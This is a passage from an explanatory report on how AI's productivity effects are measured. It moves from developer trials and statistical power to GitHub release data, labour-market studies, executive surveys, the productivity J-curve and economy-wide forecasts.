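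The fastest staff member averaged more than two main agents running at once, and the others averaged between one and one and a half. Deng points out that METR's trials may miss gains from running agents in parallel because they assign tasks one at a time. But the extra tasks people start this way may be less valuable.

Different study methods can give very different estimates of the same person's gain. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day coding with an agent, which makes the coding four times as fast, and four hours in meetings. A study of the transcripts would find a fourfold gain. Including the meetings, the researcher does work in eight hours that would have taken 20 without the agent, a 2.5-fold gain. If half of the code is worthless, the 20 hours fall to 12, a 1.5-fold gain. The researcher might give any of these numbers in a survey, and the result of a trial would depend on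 which tasks they agreed to do without the agent.

| Method | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | How does permission to use AI change the time for tasks that people submit? | 19% more time |
| Second trial, late 2025 | The same, for people and tasks that could still do without AI | 18% less time (returning developers), 4% less (new recruits) |
| Survey, early 2026 | How much faster or more valuable do people think their work is? | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |
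| Transcripts, January 2026 | How long would the work that people gave to AI have taken by hand? | 1.5 to 13 times the speed |

### Counts that rise without more value

Output counts don't require an estimate of what would have happened without AI, but they can rise even when people get no more done. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. Those tasks also took 19% longer, so developers wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked but finished about 16% fewer tasks per hour. A company that measured lines of code would have reported a gain from work that METR found took longer with AI. Some of the extra lines may have been useful, such as additional tests.

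Earlier field studies that Becker and colleagues review counted lines of code, commits or pull requests (proposed changes to a project), and found increases of 14% to 51%. Pull request counts are as easy to inflate as commit counts. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before a coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. It asked developers to split any task longer than two hours, but they did this before the coin flip, so the splitting couldn't favour either condition. The splitting did keep tasks short, which leaves less time to save.

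Counting only code that works doesn't fully solve the problem. A short research update in METR's *Notes* from March 2026 examines code changes, written by recent agents, that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of these changes.

Researchers can start more projects without finishing more papers. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March 2026 with social scientists who did not yet use coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more data-based projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Papers often take longer than six months, so the extra projects may still produce some papers. They could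 also be projects that were worth starting only because starting had become easy.

Anthropic also followed about 250 social scientists who had already adopted coding agents on their own. They produced more research than non-adopters, and an AI grader gave their work higher marks. Researchers with only this comparison might have credited the agents with the difference, but the randomized part of the trial found no increase in papers.

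### How many tasks a trial needs

A trial can also be too small to detect a real gain. Suppose a new generation of models cuts the time for a task by 8%, about what Merali estimated for a year of progress. The number of tasks a trial would need to detect this depends on how much task times vary.

Most tasks are short and a few are very long, so researchers usually analyze the logarithms of task times. An 8% saving lowers the natural logarithm of every task's time by 0.083. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.8, many tasks take more than twice as long as the typical one, or less than half as long, and the saving is about 0.104 standard deviations. The usual rule for sample size, 15.7 (often rounded to 16) divided by the square of the effect, gives about 1,450 tasks in each group.

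| True time saving | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 8% | 1,450 |
| 15% | 380 |
| 20% | 200 |
| 30% | 80 |
| 50% | 21 |

Detecting the 8% saving would take 2,900 tasks in all, more than three times as many as METR's second trial had. At two hours per task, that would cost $290,000 at $50 an hour, or $870,000 at the first trial's rate of $150 an hour.

A trial with 200 tasks per group, which is plenty to detect a 20% saving, would detect the 8% saving only about 18% of the time. In the other trials, the researchers would find no statistically significant difference between the models, and readers might conclude that better models no longer help. At this sample size, a measured saving must be at least 14.5% to count as significant, so any trial that detected the improvement would make it look almost twice as large as it was.

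Good forecasts of task time reduce the number of tasks needed. The forecasts by METR's developers had a correlation of 0.6 with actual times, so they account for 36% of the variation. Adjusting for them would cut the number of tasks needed per group from 1,450 to about 930. The true requirement may be higher, though, because several tasks by the same developer provide less information than the same number by different people.

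The interval around a result is therefore more useful than whether the researchers "found a difference". The interval for METR's new recruits excludes a 30% saving on the tasks they submitted. It includes both zero and 8%, so the trial could not have told apart a tool that did nothing and one a full generation better.

### Trials that people will join

METR has proposed several ways to replace its old design. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Researchers could also give each developer AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join because they could be left without AI for the whole trial. The results would be less precise, since developers differ so much from one another. METR also plans to use more careful surveys,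 records of AI use in ordinary work, and tests of what agents can do alone.

Another proposal is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or its stronger Claude Fable 5, released in June. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

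This design avoids several problems because everyone has AI, nobody can withhold a task, and task difficulty doesn't vary. People can keep improving their score for the whole eight hours, so quick participants don't run out of things to do. The effect is also large enough to detect in a small trial. If people's times varied as much as the task times in the earlier example, about 29 people per group would be enough to detect a 1.8-fold speedup. But this was a pilot with one task, and that kind of task suits AI because the program's running time immediately shows whether a change has worked. Merali's office tasks had no such signal, and a stronger model did not raise people's grades there.

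Anthropic's trial with social scientists also avoided asking people to give up AI, but it recruited only people who had not adopted coding agents, which left out the keenest users. The control group could also use any AI it liked. Among those who got Claude Code, 39% used AI for robustness checks, which test whether a result survives other reasonable choices of method, compared with 28% of the control group. If a tool doubled the output of the additional 11% who changed their habits and did nothing for the others, average output would rise by only about 11%. A trial of access to a tool can therefore find a small effect even when the tool has a large effect on the people who start using it.

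METR has also tried measuring the result of the work instead of the people doing it. In an assessment of Anthropic that ended in October 2026, it examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. This method didn't require anyone to work without AI, but it had no control group, so METR had to judge how much of the change to credit to AI.

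*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 recommendations for these trials. Researchers should measure how well people use AI before assigning them to groups, keep the model version fixed, and record who actually uses the tool. They should first compare everyone by assigned group, whether or not they followed the instructions, and then estimate the effect on those who did. People without AI should have the same screen layout as people with it, so that a better interface isn't mistaken for a better model.

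The guidelines also recommend a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before researchers claim a new effect. Detecting the 8% saving then takes about 2,450 tasks per group instead of 1,450. Testing whether AI helps some people more than others, such as beginners more than experts, takes roughly four times the sample needed for the main effect.

The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers have no better information. This is reasonable for a trial comparing AI with no AI, but far too optimistic for one comparing two model generations. A trial planned for an effect of 0.35 would have about 217 tasks per group, and at the stricter threshold it would detect the 8% saving only about 4% of the time.

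No analysis can recover results that researchers do not publish. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. The guidelines call for researchers to register their plans in advance, which would at least show that such studies exist.

They also offer a standard sentence for reporting results, which names the people and tasks, the kind of access to AI, the comparison, the size of the effect and the period. For METR's first trial, it would read roughly: "Between February and June 2025, experienced developers working on large projects they knew well took 19% longer (interval 2% to 39%) to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools than when they were not."

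## Why time saved at the desk may not reach company and national figures

Even a perfect measurement of one worker's gain would not show how much of it reaches the employer or the country. Someone has to turn the saved hour into something a customer will pay for, and statisticians have to count it. The gain can shrink at each step. Software is the best place to observe this because every stage of the work leaves a public record.

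### From lines of code to released software

Developers on GitHub bundle their commits into a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before merging it into the project. They occasionally package the project as a release, a numbered version for people to install.

Demirer and colleagues measured the effect of AI tools at every stage, not only on commits. They dated each developer's first use from GitHub's public records and Microsoft's confidential data on its Copilot tools. They took their comparison developers from a year earlier because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. They compared each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption with their average before it. Before adoption, the two groups followed the same trend at every stage.

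| Stage | Autocomplete, 2022 | Interactive agents, 2025 | Autonomous agents, 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none possible | 30% |

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* rounds the figures in the last column to 180% more coding activity, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Each total adds up separate estimates that come partly from different people, since some adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others adopted agents in 2025. Nobody has measured a 30% rise in releases in a single group.

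The release figures are also the weakest evidence in the table. A percentage change can be calculated only from a starting level above zero, so the researchers could use only developers who had made a release in the weeks before adoption, about a quarter of the autocomplete group. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, while users of GitHub's interactive agent made about 1% more (standard error 8 points) and users of OpenAI's Codex about 0% more (standard error 4 points).

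Wordier code could explain some of the rise in lines, but it would not raise the number of releases. Developers might also have split the same work into more commits, but the number of lines per commit did not fall. A more serious concern is that the effect on releases built up gradually, and 30 weeks may be too short to see all of it.

### Review, approval and customers

Suppose a team's developers write eight pull requests a week and its one experienced reviewer can check ten. An AI tool raises the developers' output to 20. The team merges ten a week, a gain of 25%, and the review queue grows by ten every week. If a second tool raises output to 50, the team still merges ten. A trial that timed the developers would show a large benefit from the second tool, but the company would merge no more code unless the tool also made code quicker to review or the developers spent some of their saved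 time reviewing.

Demirer and colleagues estimate how tight such limits are. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work, such as review and coordination. If one stage's output grows by a factor A and people do no more work at the next stage, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75·A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight of the earlier stage's output. The exponents come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor replacement for human review. The researchers chose both numbers to fit the results for autocomplete. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula repeatedly to that increase gives 54% more files, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases, which is close to the first column of the table.

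If A grows without limit, so that writing code takes no time, the formula gives 59% more files but only 9.5% more releases. By this estimate, the autocomplete of 2022 had already produced almost all the increase in releases that faster typing of code could bring.

The fit is rough, with two parameters chosen to match five numbers. The limit is also tighter than it would be in practice, because the calculation assumes that people never move time from writing to reviewing. The agents of 2025 exceeded that limit, raising releases by about 20%, probably because they also helped with the later stages. Autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, raised pull requests by more than they raised commits. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the later work.

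Some of the later work is approval, and faster tools don't reduce an approver's liability for mistakes. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) quotes Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, on banks that worry about hacks or having to pay for something an agent bought against a customer's wishes. Hornby says anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity".

Releasing more software may not lead to more use of it. Demirer and colleagues followed new apps in several online stores. New iPhone and iPad apps ran at 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. Releases on Google's Android store had been falling for years and recovered modestly, from 42,000 to 60,000. Yet the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first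 three months did not rise in any of these stores.

The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the extra apps are niche products that suit a few people very well. That may go too far, because even if the share of apps with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, their number still rises as long as total releases grow by more than half. The flat totals are harder to dismiss, but they could mean either that the extra apps are poor or that people have no more time for apps than before and no easy way to find the good ones. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

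### Where Danish workers' saved time went

Most jobs have no equivalent of GitHub, so researchers have to look at pay and hours. The most thorough study is Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024, they worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots should be most useful, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

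Chatbot users already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT, by about 9% where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4% where it did not. The gap did not change in the following two years, and the estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours above 2%. Daily users, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, and those who had used chatbots since 2023 also saw no change. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce staff hours either, so employers were not using the saved time to cut payroll.

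Among users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure (people could give more than one answer). Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. About 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers promoted chatbots, compared with 8% where employers did not. About 35% of these new AI-related tasks consisted of checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules. Many teachers reported looking for homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of chatbots.

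Finding no effect on pay does not rule out an effect on output. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, put average time savings at 3%. If workers had received all of that as pay, their earnings would have risen by about 3%, which the newer estimates rule out. If employers had passed on half of it, earnings would have risen by 1.5%, which the estimates allow. The records do not cover firms' sales after 2022, so they would not show higher output at the same pay.

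The comparison would also miss any effect that reached users and non-users equally, though 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. The data end in December 2024, before coding agents became common. The results rule out a large early effect of chatbots on pay, even among enthusiasts, but they are weak evidence about today's tools.

### What executives report

Executives can see a firm's output as well as its wage bill. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The responses came in between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The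 first version of the paper, which Imas describes, put the share reporting no effect at over 80%.

The executives expected more from the next three years, predicting an average productivity gain of 1.4%. They expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so about half of the gain would come from employing fewer people.

An executive who reports "no effect" may mean an effect too small to notice. In a firm with 118 employees, a 1% gain is roughly one person's work, and sales can easily change by more than that from year to year for other reasons. These executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so their experience of it was limited.

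*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses 748 responses from finance chiefs, mostly to the US survey that Duke University runs with two Federal Reserve banks. The average respondent said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. When the researchers calculated the gain implied by AI's effects on revenue and staffing, they got about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. For a firm with the survey's median revenue of $46 million, 1.8% is about $830,000 a year and 0.4% is about $180,000.

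Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects delay, since better products and faster work take time to bring in revenue. Executives may also overestimate how much AI helps, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Falling prices could also hide gains. If an accounting firm's workers prepare twice as many tax returns in the same time and the firm halves its fee, its revenue per worker stays the same. National statistics can still capture that gain if statisticians track the price of a tax return.

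Spending so far has been modest. The median firm in the survey had 118 employees, and median planned AI spending for 2026 was $35,000, or about $300 per employee for a firm of that size. More than 40% of firms had not invested in AI in 2025, most often because they considered the technology immature. Among those that had, gains were larger when firms aimed to develop better products or reach more customers than when they aimed to cut costs. Imas describes a similar pattern in an older study by Babina and colleagues, in which firms that invested in AI up to 2018 grew faster by launching more products but did not raise sales per worker.

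The strongest evidence of company-level gains comes from Europe. Aldasoro and colleagues, also in Imas's review, compared more than 12,000 European firms surveyed between 2019 and 2024 with similar US firms, to separate AI's effect from the tendency of good firms to adopt it. They estimate that AI raised output per worker by 4% on average, and by considerably more at firms that also spent heavily on training. Their data cover every kind of AI, much of it older than chatbots, so the result doesn't directly contradict the executives. But it shows that gains can reach company accounts when firms do more than adopt new software.

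Peck reports figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, in which revenue per worker and profit margins are flat at large US companies in the S&P 500 index, excluding the seven biggest technology firms. Layoffs may be part of the reason. Mark Ma, in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), describes research on millions of employee reviews in which firms whose workers were more hostile to AI were also less productive. Ma believes that cutting jobs in the name of AI creates the hostility and cancels the gains. But workers at struggling firms may also be gloomier about everything, including AI.

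### The computer-era paradox

Economists offered several explanations for Solow's puzzle about computers, and people now apply them to AI. One is that computers were still a small part of all business equipment, so even a very high return on them would barely have raised the national total.

Estimates of how widely AI is used depend on what counts as use. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, reports that the Census Bureau found 17% of US firms using AI in March 2026, while a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey a few months earlier found 88%. The Census sample is mostly small firms and McKinsey's is mostly large ones. Among workers, Gallup found that 50% had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it every day.

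If those daily users each gained 15%, as the customer support agents did with their assistant, and all of that gain reached national output, output per hour would be about 2% higher. That is less than 0.7 points a year over the three years since ChatGPT's release. Published estimates are smaller. Imas cites the St. Louis Federal Reserve's figure of up to 1.3% in total, which is based on workers' own reports of time saved, and a Penn Wharton estimate of 0.01 points for 2025.

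A second explanation is that the statistics miss the benefits. A clearer letter from a doctor or a quicker reply from a helpline is worth something to the person who gets it, but nobody pays extra for it. The headline US productivity measure covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes government, so time saved by public school teachers cannot appear in it. But mismeasurement explains weak growth only if it is getting worse, because missing the same share of output every year would understate output without changing its growth rate.

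The third explanation is delay. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, as Peck notes. Baslandze and colleagues summarize the debate over computers. Fernald and Ramnath documented that productivity growth sped up in the 1990s, and argued that the benefits appeared where firms had reorganized production to use the new technology. Robert Gordon, an economist who doubted that computers would ever matter as much as the great inventions of the past, thought even the improved figures fell short. So the gains from computers did come late, but economists still disagreed about how large they were.

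### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modeled this delay in 2021, and Imas summarizes their model. A firm that adopts a technology such as AI has to redesign its work, retrain people and clean up its data. This work is an investment because it pays off in later years, but accountants treat most of it as ordinary wage costs. Measured productivity therefore dips while firms are investing and rises strongly once the investment pays off, forming a J-shaped curve.

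Let p be true output per hour, which includes the new know-how, and let n be the share of true output that consists of this unmeasured investment. Measured output per hour is then

m = (1 − n)·p

Measured growth is too low while n is rising and too high while n is falling. If n is constant, measured growth is correct, but the measured level is too low.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It assigns four of them to reorganize work around AI in the first year, eight in the second, four in the third, and none after that. Each year that one person spends reorganizing makes each worker still in production 0.25% more productive from the following year on.

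| Year | Workers reorganizing | Measured output | Output including the investment | Measured growth | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 4 | 96 | 100 | −4.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 92.9 | 100.9 | −3.2% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 98.9 | 102.9 | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 104 | 104 | 5.2% | 1.1% |

Over the four years, both measures rise by 4%. But data from only the first two years would suggest that AI had cut productivity by 7%, and data from only years three and four would suggest that it was adding almost 6% a year. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their method to computers and software and found that counting the missing investment made total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs) 15.9% higher than the official figure. Imas reports that Kristina McElheran and colleagues have found signs of the same dip among firms that adopted AI.

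For the J-curve to cancel a 1.5% gain, an extra 1.5% or so of working time would have to go into adopting AI, an average of 36 minutes a week for every worker in the country. In the Danish survey, about 17% of users at the most active workplaces had new AI tasks, and roughly a quarter of those tasks were about integrating AI into the workplace. That is around one user in 20, and each would have to spend some 12 hours a week on this work to reach the average. The estimate is crude because it leaves out training and managers' time, but it suggests that the J-curve accounted for only part of any missing gain in late 2024.

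Checking AI's output, the larger group of new tasks, doesn't fit a J-curve because firms have to keep doing it for as long as they use the tool. The time this takes will fall only if the tool becomes reliable enough to need less checking.

### The US figures in 2026

Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the climb had begun. Imas reports his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%. Government statisticians had just cut their estimate of payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs while economic output stayed strong. Fewer workers producing the same output means higher productivity, but about 160 million people were on payrolls, so the revision alone raised measured output per worker by only about a quarter of a percent.

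Jason Furman, a former White House economist who had been sceptical, adopted a similar view in March. Productivity in the nonfarm business sector was 2.2% above what the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, before the pandemic. It had grown 2.8% over the latest year, 2.5% a year over two years and 2.2% a year over six. Furman measured from one peak of the business cycle to the next, to avoid mistaking a recovery for a trend, and found the strongest growth since 1973 apart from the dotcom years.

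If productivity grew by 2.2% a year over six years and by 2.5% over the last two, it must have grown by about 2% a year over the first four, up to the end of 2023, when few people were using AI seriously at work. Compared with those four years, growth has sped up by about half a point, not the 1.3 points that Brynjolfsson's comparison gives. Something other than AI was already lifting growth, and Ma's article mentions remote work and downsizing in the technology industry as possible causes.

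By autumn, assessments were more cautious. In November, Peck wrote that AI was not yet clearly visible in the productivity numbers, and Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Furman also separated the use of AI from the building of it. Building a data centre adds to gross domestic product (GDP) immediately, whether or not anyone ever benefits from the computing inside. Imports don't count towards GDP, so a $100 billion centre with $70 billion of imported chips and equipment adds $30 billion to US GDP. Furman estimated that data-centre building had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom that came with it.

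Building data centres could account for only a small part of the rise in productivity, even if it had needed no extra hours of work. It matters more for interpreting the growth figures, because strong GDP growth can come from construction. Statisticians also count data centres immediately, unlike the hidden investment in the J-curve.

### Delay or absence

National figures may take far too long to show whether AI has raised productivity. Suppose AI adds 0.4 points a year to productivity growth, and growth varies by about one point from year to year for other reasons. The average over N years then has a standard error of 1/√N points, so it would take 25 years for 0.4 to be twice the standard error. An effect of one point a year would need only four years, but effects of the size that executives expect would be hard to distinguish from normal variation until long after the decisions that depend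 on them.

Comparisons between firms can show sooner whether the gain is late or absent. If it is late, firms that reorganized early should dip first and then pull ahead of similar firms that started later, by a margin that grows with the amount they spent on reorganizing. If there is no gain, the early firms will end up level with the rest once they finish reorganizing. Researchers would need to record how much time firms spend on training and redesign, which almost no survey does. Asking when that work ended would be just as useful.

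Executives' forecasts can also be used to test the delay explanation. Baslandze and colleagues found that finance chiefs expected the implied gain to roughly double in 2026, to more than 2% in finance and high-skill services. If the next survey finds such gains, the case for delay becomes much stronger. If it finds about 0.5% again, along with another forecast of a doubling the next year, the delay explanation will have failed its first test. A few such failures would not disprove it, as the case of computers showed, but each one should lower our confidence in it.

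Software should be the first field to show whether delay is the main problem, because it has the best AI tools and can reach customers fastest. If delay is the main problem, releases by the developers who adopted agents in 2025 should keep rising until their growth is closer to the growth in commits, and people should start to use the new apps. If releases level off at 20% or 30% above their old rate while unreleased code keeps accumulating, the limit is more likely to be review or demand, and waiting will not remove it.

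## What this means for forecasts of AI's economic effect

National statistics are slow to reflect AI's effect, so economists usually forecast it from individual tasks. They take the gains measured in trials, estimate how much of the economy consists of similar tasks, and multiply the two. Two forecasts that share most of this method put AI's contribution over ten years at 0.7% and 20%.

### From one task to the whole economy

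The multiplication rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose road haulage accounts for 5% of what an economy spends on production, and it becomes 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce about 0.5% more from the same inputs. For AI, the usual version is

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × saving in labour cost on those tasks × labour's share of costs

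The last factor is included because AI saves people's time but doesn't reduce the cost of their offices and equipment. Productivity here means output per unit of all inputs. The theorem is exact only for small changes. After a large change, the gain also depends on how much people switch to whatever has become cheaper.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI in a paper that first circulated in 2024. An earlier study had estimated that language models could speed up 19.9% of the work in the economy. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find only 23% of that worth automating within ten years, a figure from research on computer vision. Early trials with writers and call-centre staff suggested a saving of 27%, and labour accounted for 57% of the cost. The result is

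0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

Acemoglu's first estimate was 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on the first version of his paper, warns readers not to mistake the figure for a yearly rate. The blogger would have found 0.7% a year plausible. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to under 0.55% because he judged the tasks in the early trials unusually easy for AI to learn.

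The formula counts only the savings from doing existing work more cheaply. The main objection in *Contra Acemoglu on AI* is that this leaves out the effects that could matter most, above all those on research. If more scientific fields came to rely on heavy computing, productivity growth could double, and an estimate based on savings in work such as call centres would miss it.

### From 0.7% to 20%

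Merali kept Acemoglu's first and last factors and changed the two in the middle. In the 2025 trial, office professionals with AI earned 81.3% more base pay per minute, three times the gain that Acemoglu had used. Merali then assumed that each year of better models would keep cutting task times by 8%, and took the fifth year to represent the decade:

1.813 / 0.92⁵ ≈ 2.751

People would work 2.751 times as fast as they do without AI, a gain of 175.1%. Finally, Merali dropped the 23% factor, reasoning that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's pay. The remaining factors, 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, multiply to about 20%.

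| Change to Acemoglu's calculation, one after another | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Starting gain of 81.3% instead of 27% | 2.1% |
| Five years of 8% improvement | 4.6% |
| All the affected tasks worth automating, instead of 23% | 19.9% |

The last change, removing the 23% factor, has the largest effect and is the only one not based on the experiment. With the factor restored, the forecast is 4.6%. The factor is probably too low for language models, because firms often have to build a separate computer-vision system for each task, whereas a chatbot works on many tasks without special development. But firms have to pay not only to run the model but also to connect it to their records, learn to use it and check its output. If half of the affected tasks were worth automating, the forecast would be about 10%.

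The starting gain is doubtful too. The 81.3% figure depends on the adjusted baseline, and the unadjusted rise of 50% would give a forecast of 14%. Starting from the average time saved, two minutes in 27, would give about 7%. The 8% yearly improvement partly reflects the difference between having AI and not having it, which the starting gain already counts.

The calculation also uses an increase in speed, 175.1%, where Hulten's theorem requires a saving in cost, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who works 2.751 times as fast needs 36% of the time and so saves 64%. Using 64% instead gives a product of about 7%, or 1.7% with the 23% factor.

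Merali's 20% is still a possible answer, but it needs an assumption that the paper doesn't state. The formula for uplift in value, which described the engineer who divided a day between code and documents, also works for an economy that divides its spending between tasks. With a 2.751-fold speedup on 11.3% of costs (19.9% of tasks times labour's 57%), it gives these gains:

| Elasticity of substitution | All the affected tasks | 23% of them |
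|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 19.9% | 4.6% |

Merali's product is exactly the result for an elasticity of 2, at which spending shifts strongly towards the work that AI has made cheaper. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, note that the standard models of automation treat tasks as complements, which means an elasticity below 1. The forecast is then closer to 10% than 20%, even if every affected task is worth automating.

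Merali's forecast is too low on its own assumptions because it uses the speedup from the fifth year. By the tenth year, people would be about 4.2 times as fast as without AI, and the same calculation would give a productivity gain of 36%. The fifth year is a fair average for the decade, but readers of a forecast usually want to know how much higher productivity will be at the end of it.

### What a half-hour task can't predict

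The experimental tasks took 20 to 60 minutes, and an 8% yearly saving seems unlikely to continue for long on work that short. By Merali's figures, a task that takes 25 minutes by hand takes about 14 with AI now and would take 6 after ten years. In those six minutes, a person would have to read the brief, explain it to the model and check the answer.

The existing trial tested short tasks in a chat window, and a trial of week-long projects with agents might find a much larger gain. But participants in the existing trial received complete assignments with the documents attached. Much of the work in the 19.9% doesn't arrive in that form, so applying an 81% gain to all of it may overstate the effect.

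The forecast counts only speed, so the flat quality of assisted work matters less to it than one might expect. If people keep producing work of about the same quality however good the model is, the forecast leaves nothing out. If they learn to leave good answers alone, the improvement in quality would be in addition to the 20%. Quality would also improve if firms stopped asking people to edit the answers, but then the speed of an assisted person would no longer be the right thing to extrapolate.

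### The tasks people give to Claude

For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Tamkin and McCrory studied everyday use instead of running a trial. They sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long a professional would have needed for each task and how long the user had actually spent. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes by hand, and Claude cut that time by about 80%.

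They matched the conversations to a US government catalogue of occupational tasks and assumed no gain on any task that did not appear in the sample. The tasks that did appear account for roughly 11% of wages. At an elasticity of 1, the gain in output is

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

or about 17% to 18%. Spread over ten years, this is the 1.8% a year that Anthropic reports. US labour productivity has grown at about that rate since 2019, so its growth would double. The estimate assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within the decade and that the models never improve.

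This figure is for labour productivity, so it isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's 0.7%. Multiplying it by labour's share of income gives about 1.1% a year, or some 11% over the decade, which is still about 15 times Acemoglu's estimate.

The estimated times are the weakest part. On 1,000 software tasks, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, not far below the 0.50 for the developers' estimates. But Claude could see only the conversation, and Anthropic acknowledges that much of the checking and revising happens elsewhere. If the user spends 18 minutes with Claude and another 27 minutes verifying figures and rewriting paragraphs, the 90-minute task takes 45 minutes and the speedup is 2 instead of 5. The gain over ten years then falls from 17% to about 8%. According to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, Anthropic later cut its estimate from 1.8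 to about 1.0 percentage points a year to allow for tasks on which Claude fails.

The gain could be smaller still if, as METR objects, people mainly give Claude the tasks it speeds up most within each category. The catalogue has broad entries such as preparing reports, memos and letters. Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on documents, two on routine memos and eight on letters that depend on things only the worker knows. The worker uses Claude to write the memos five times as fast. The conversations contain only memos, so the calculation applies the fivefold speedup to all ten hours. But the same documents now take 8.4 hours, a speedup of 1.19.

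If every category looked like this one, the gain over ten years would be 0.11 × ln 1.19, or about 2%. If people shifted time towards memos with an elasticity of 1, it would be about 3.5%. The example is invented, and the true share of fast tasks within a category could be much higher than a fifth. Nobody knows the share, because the catalogue doesn't divide work that finely. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues tried other elasticities between categories, but still assumed that all work within a category speeds up equally.

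### When physical work sets the limit

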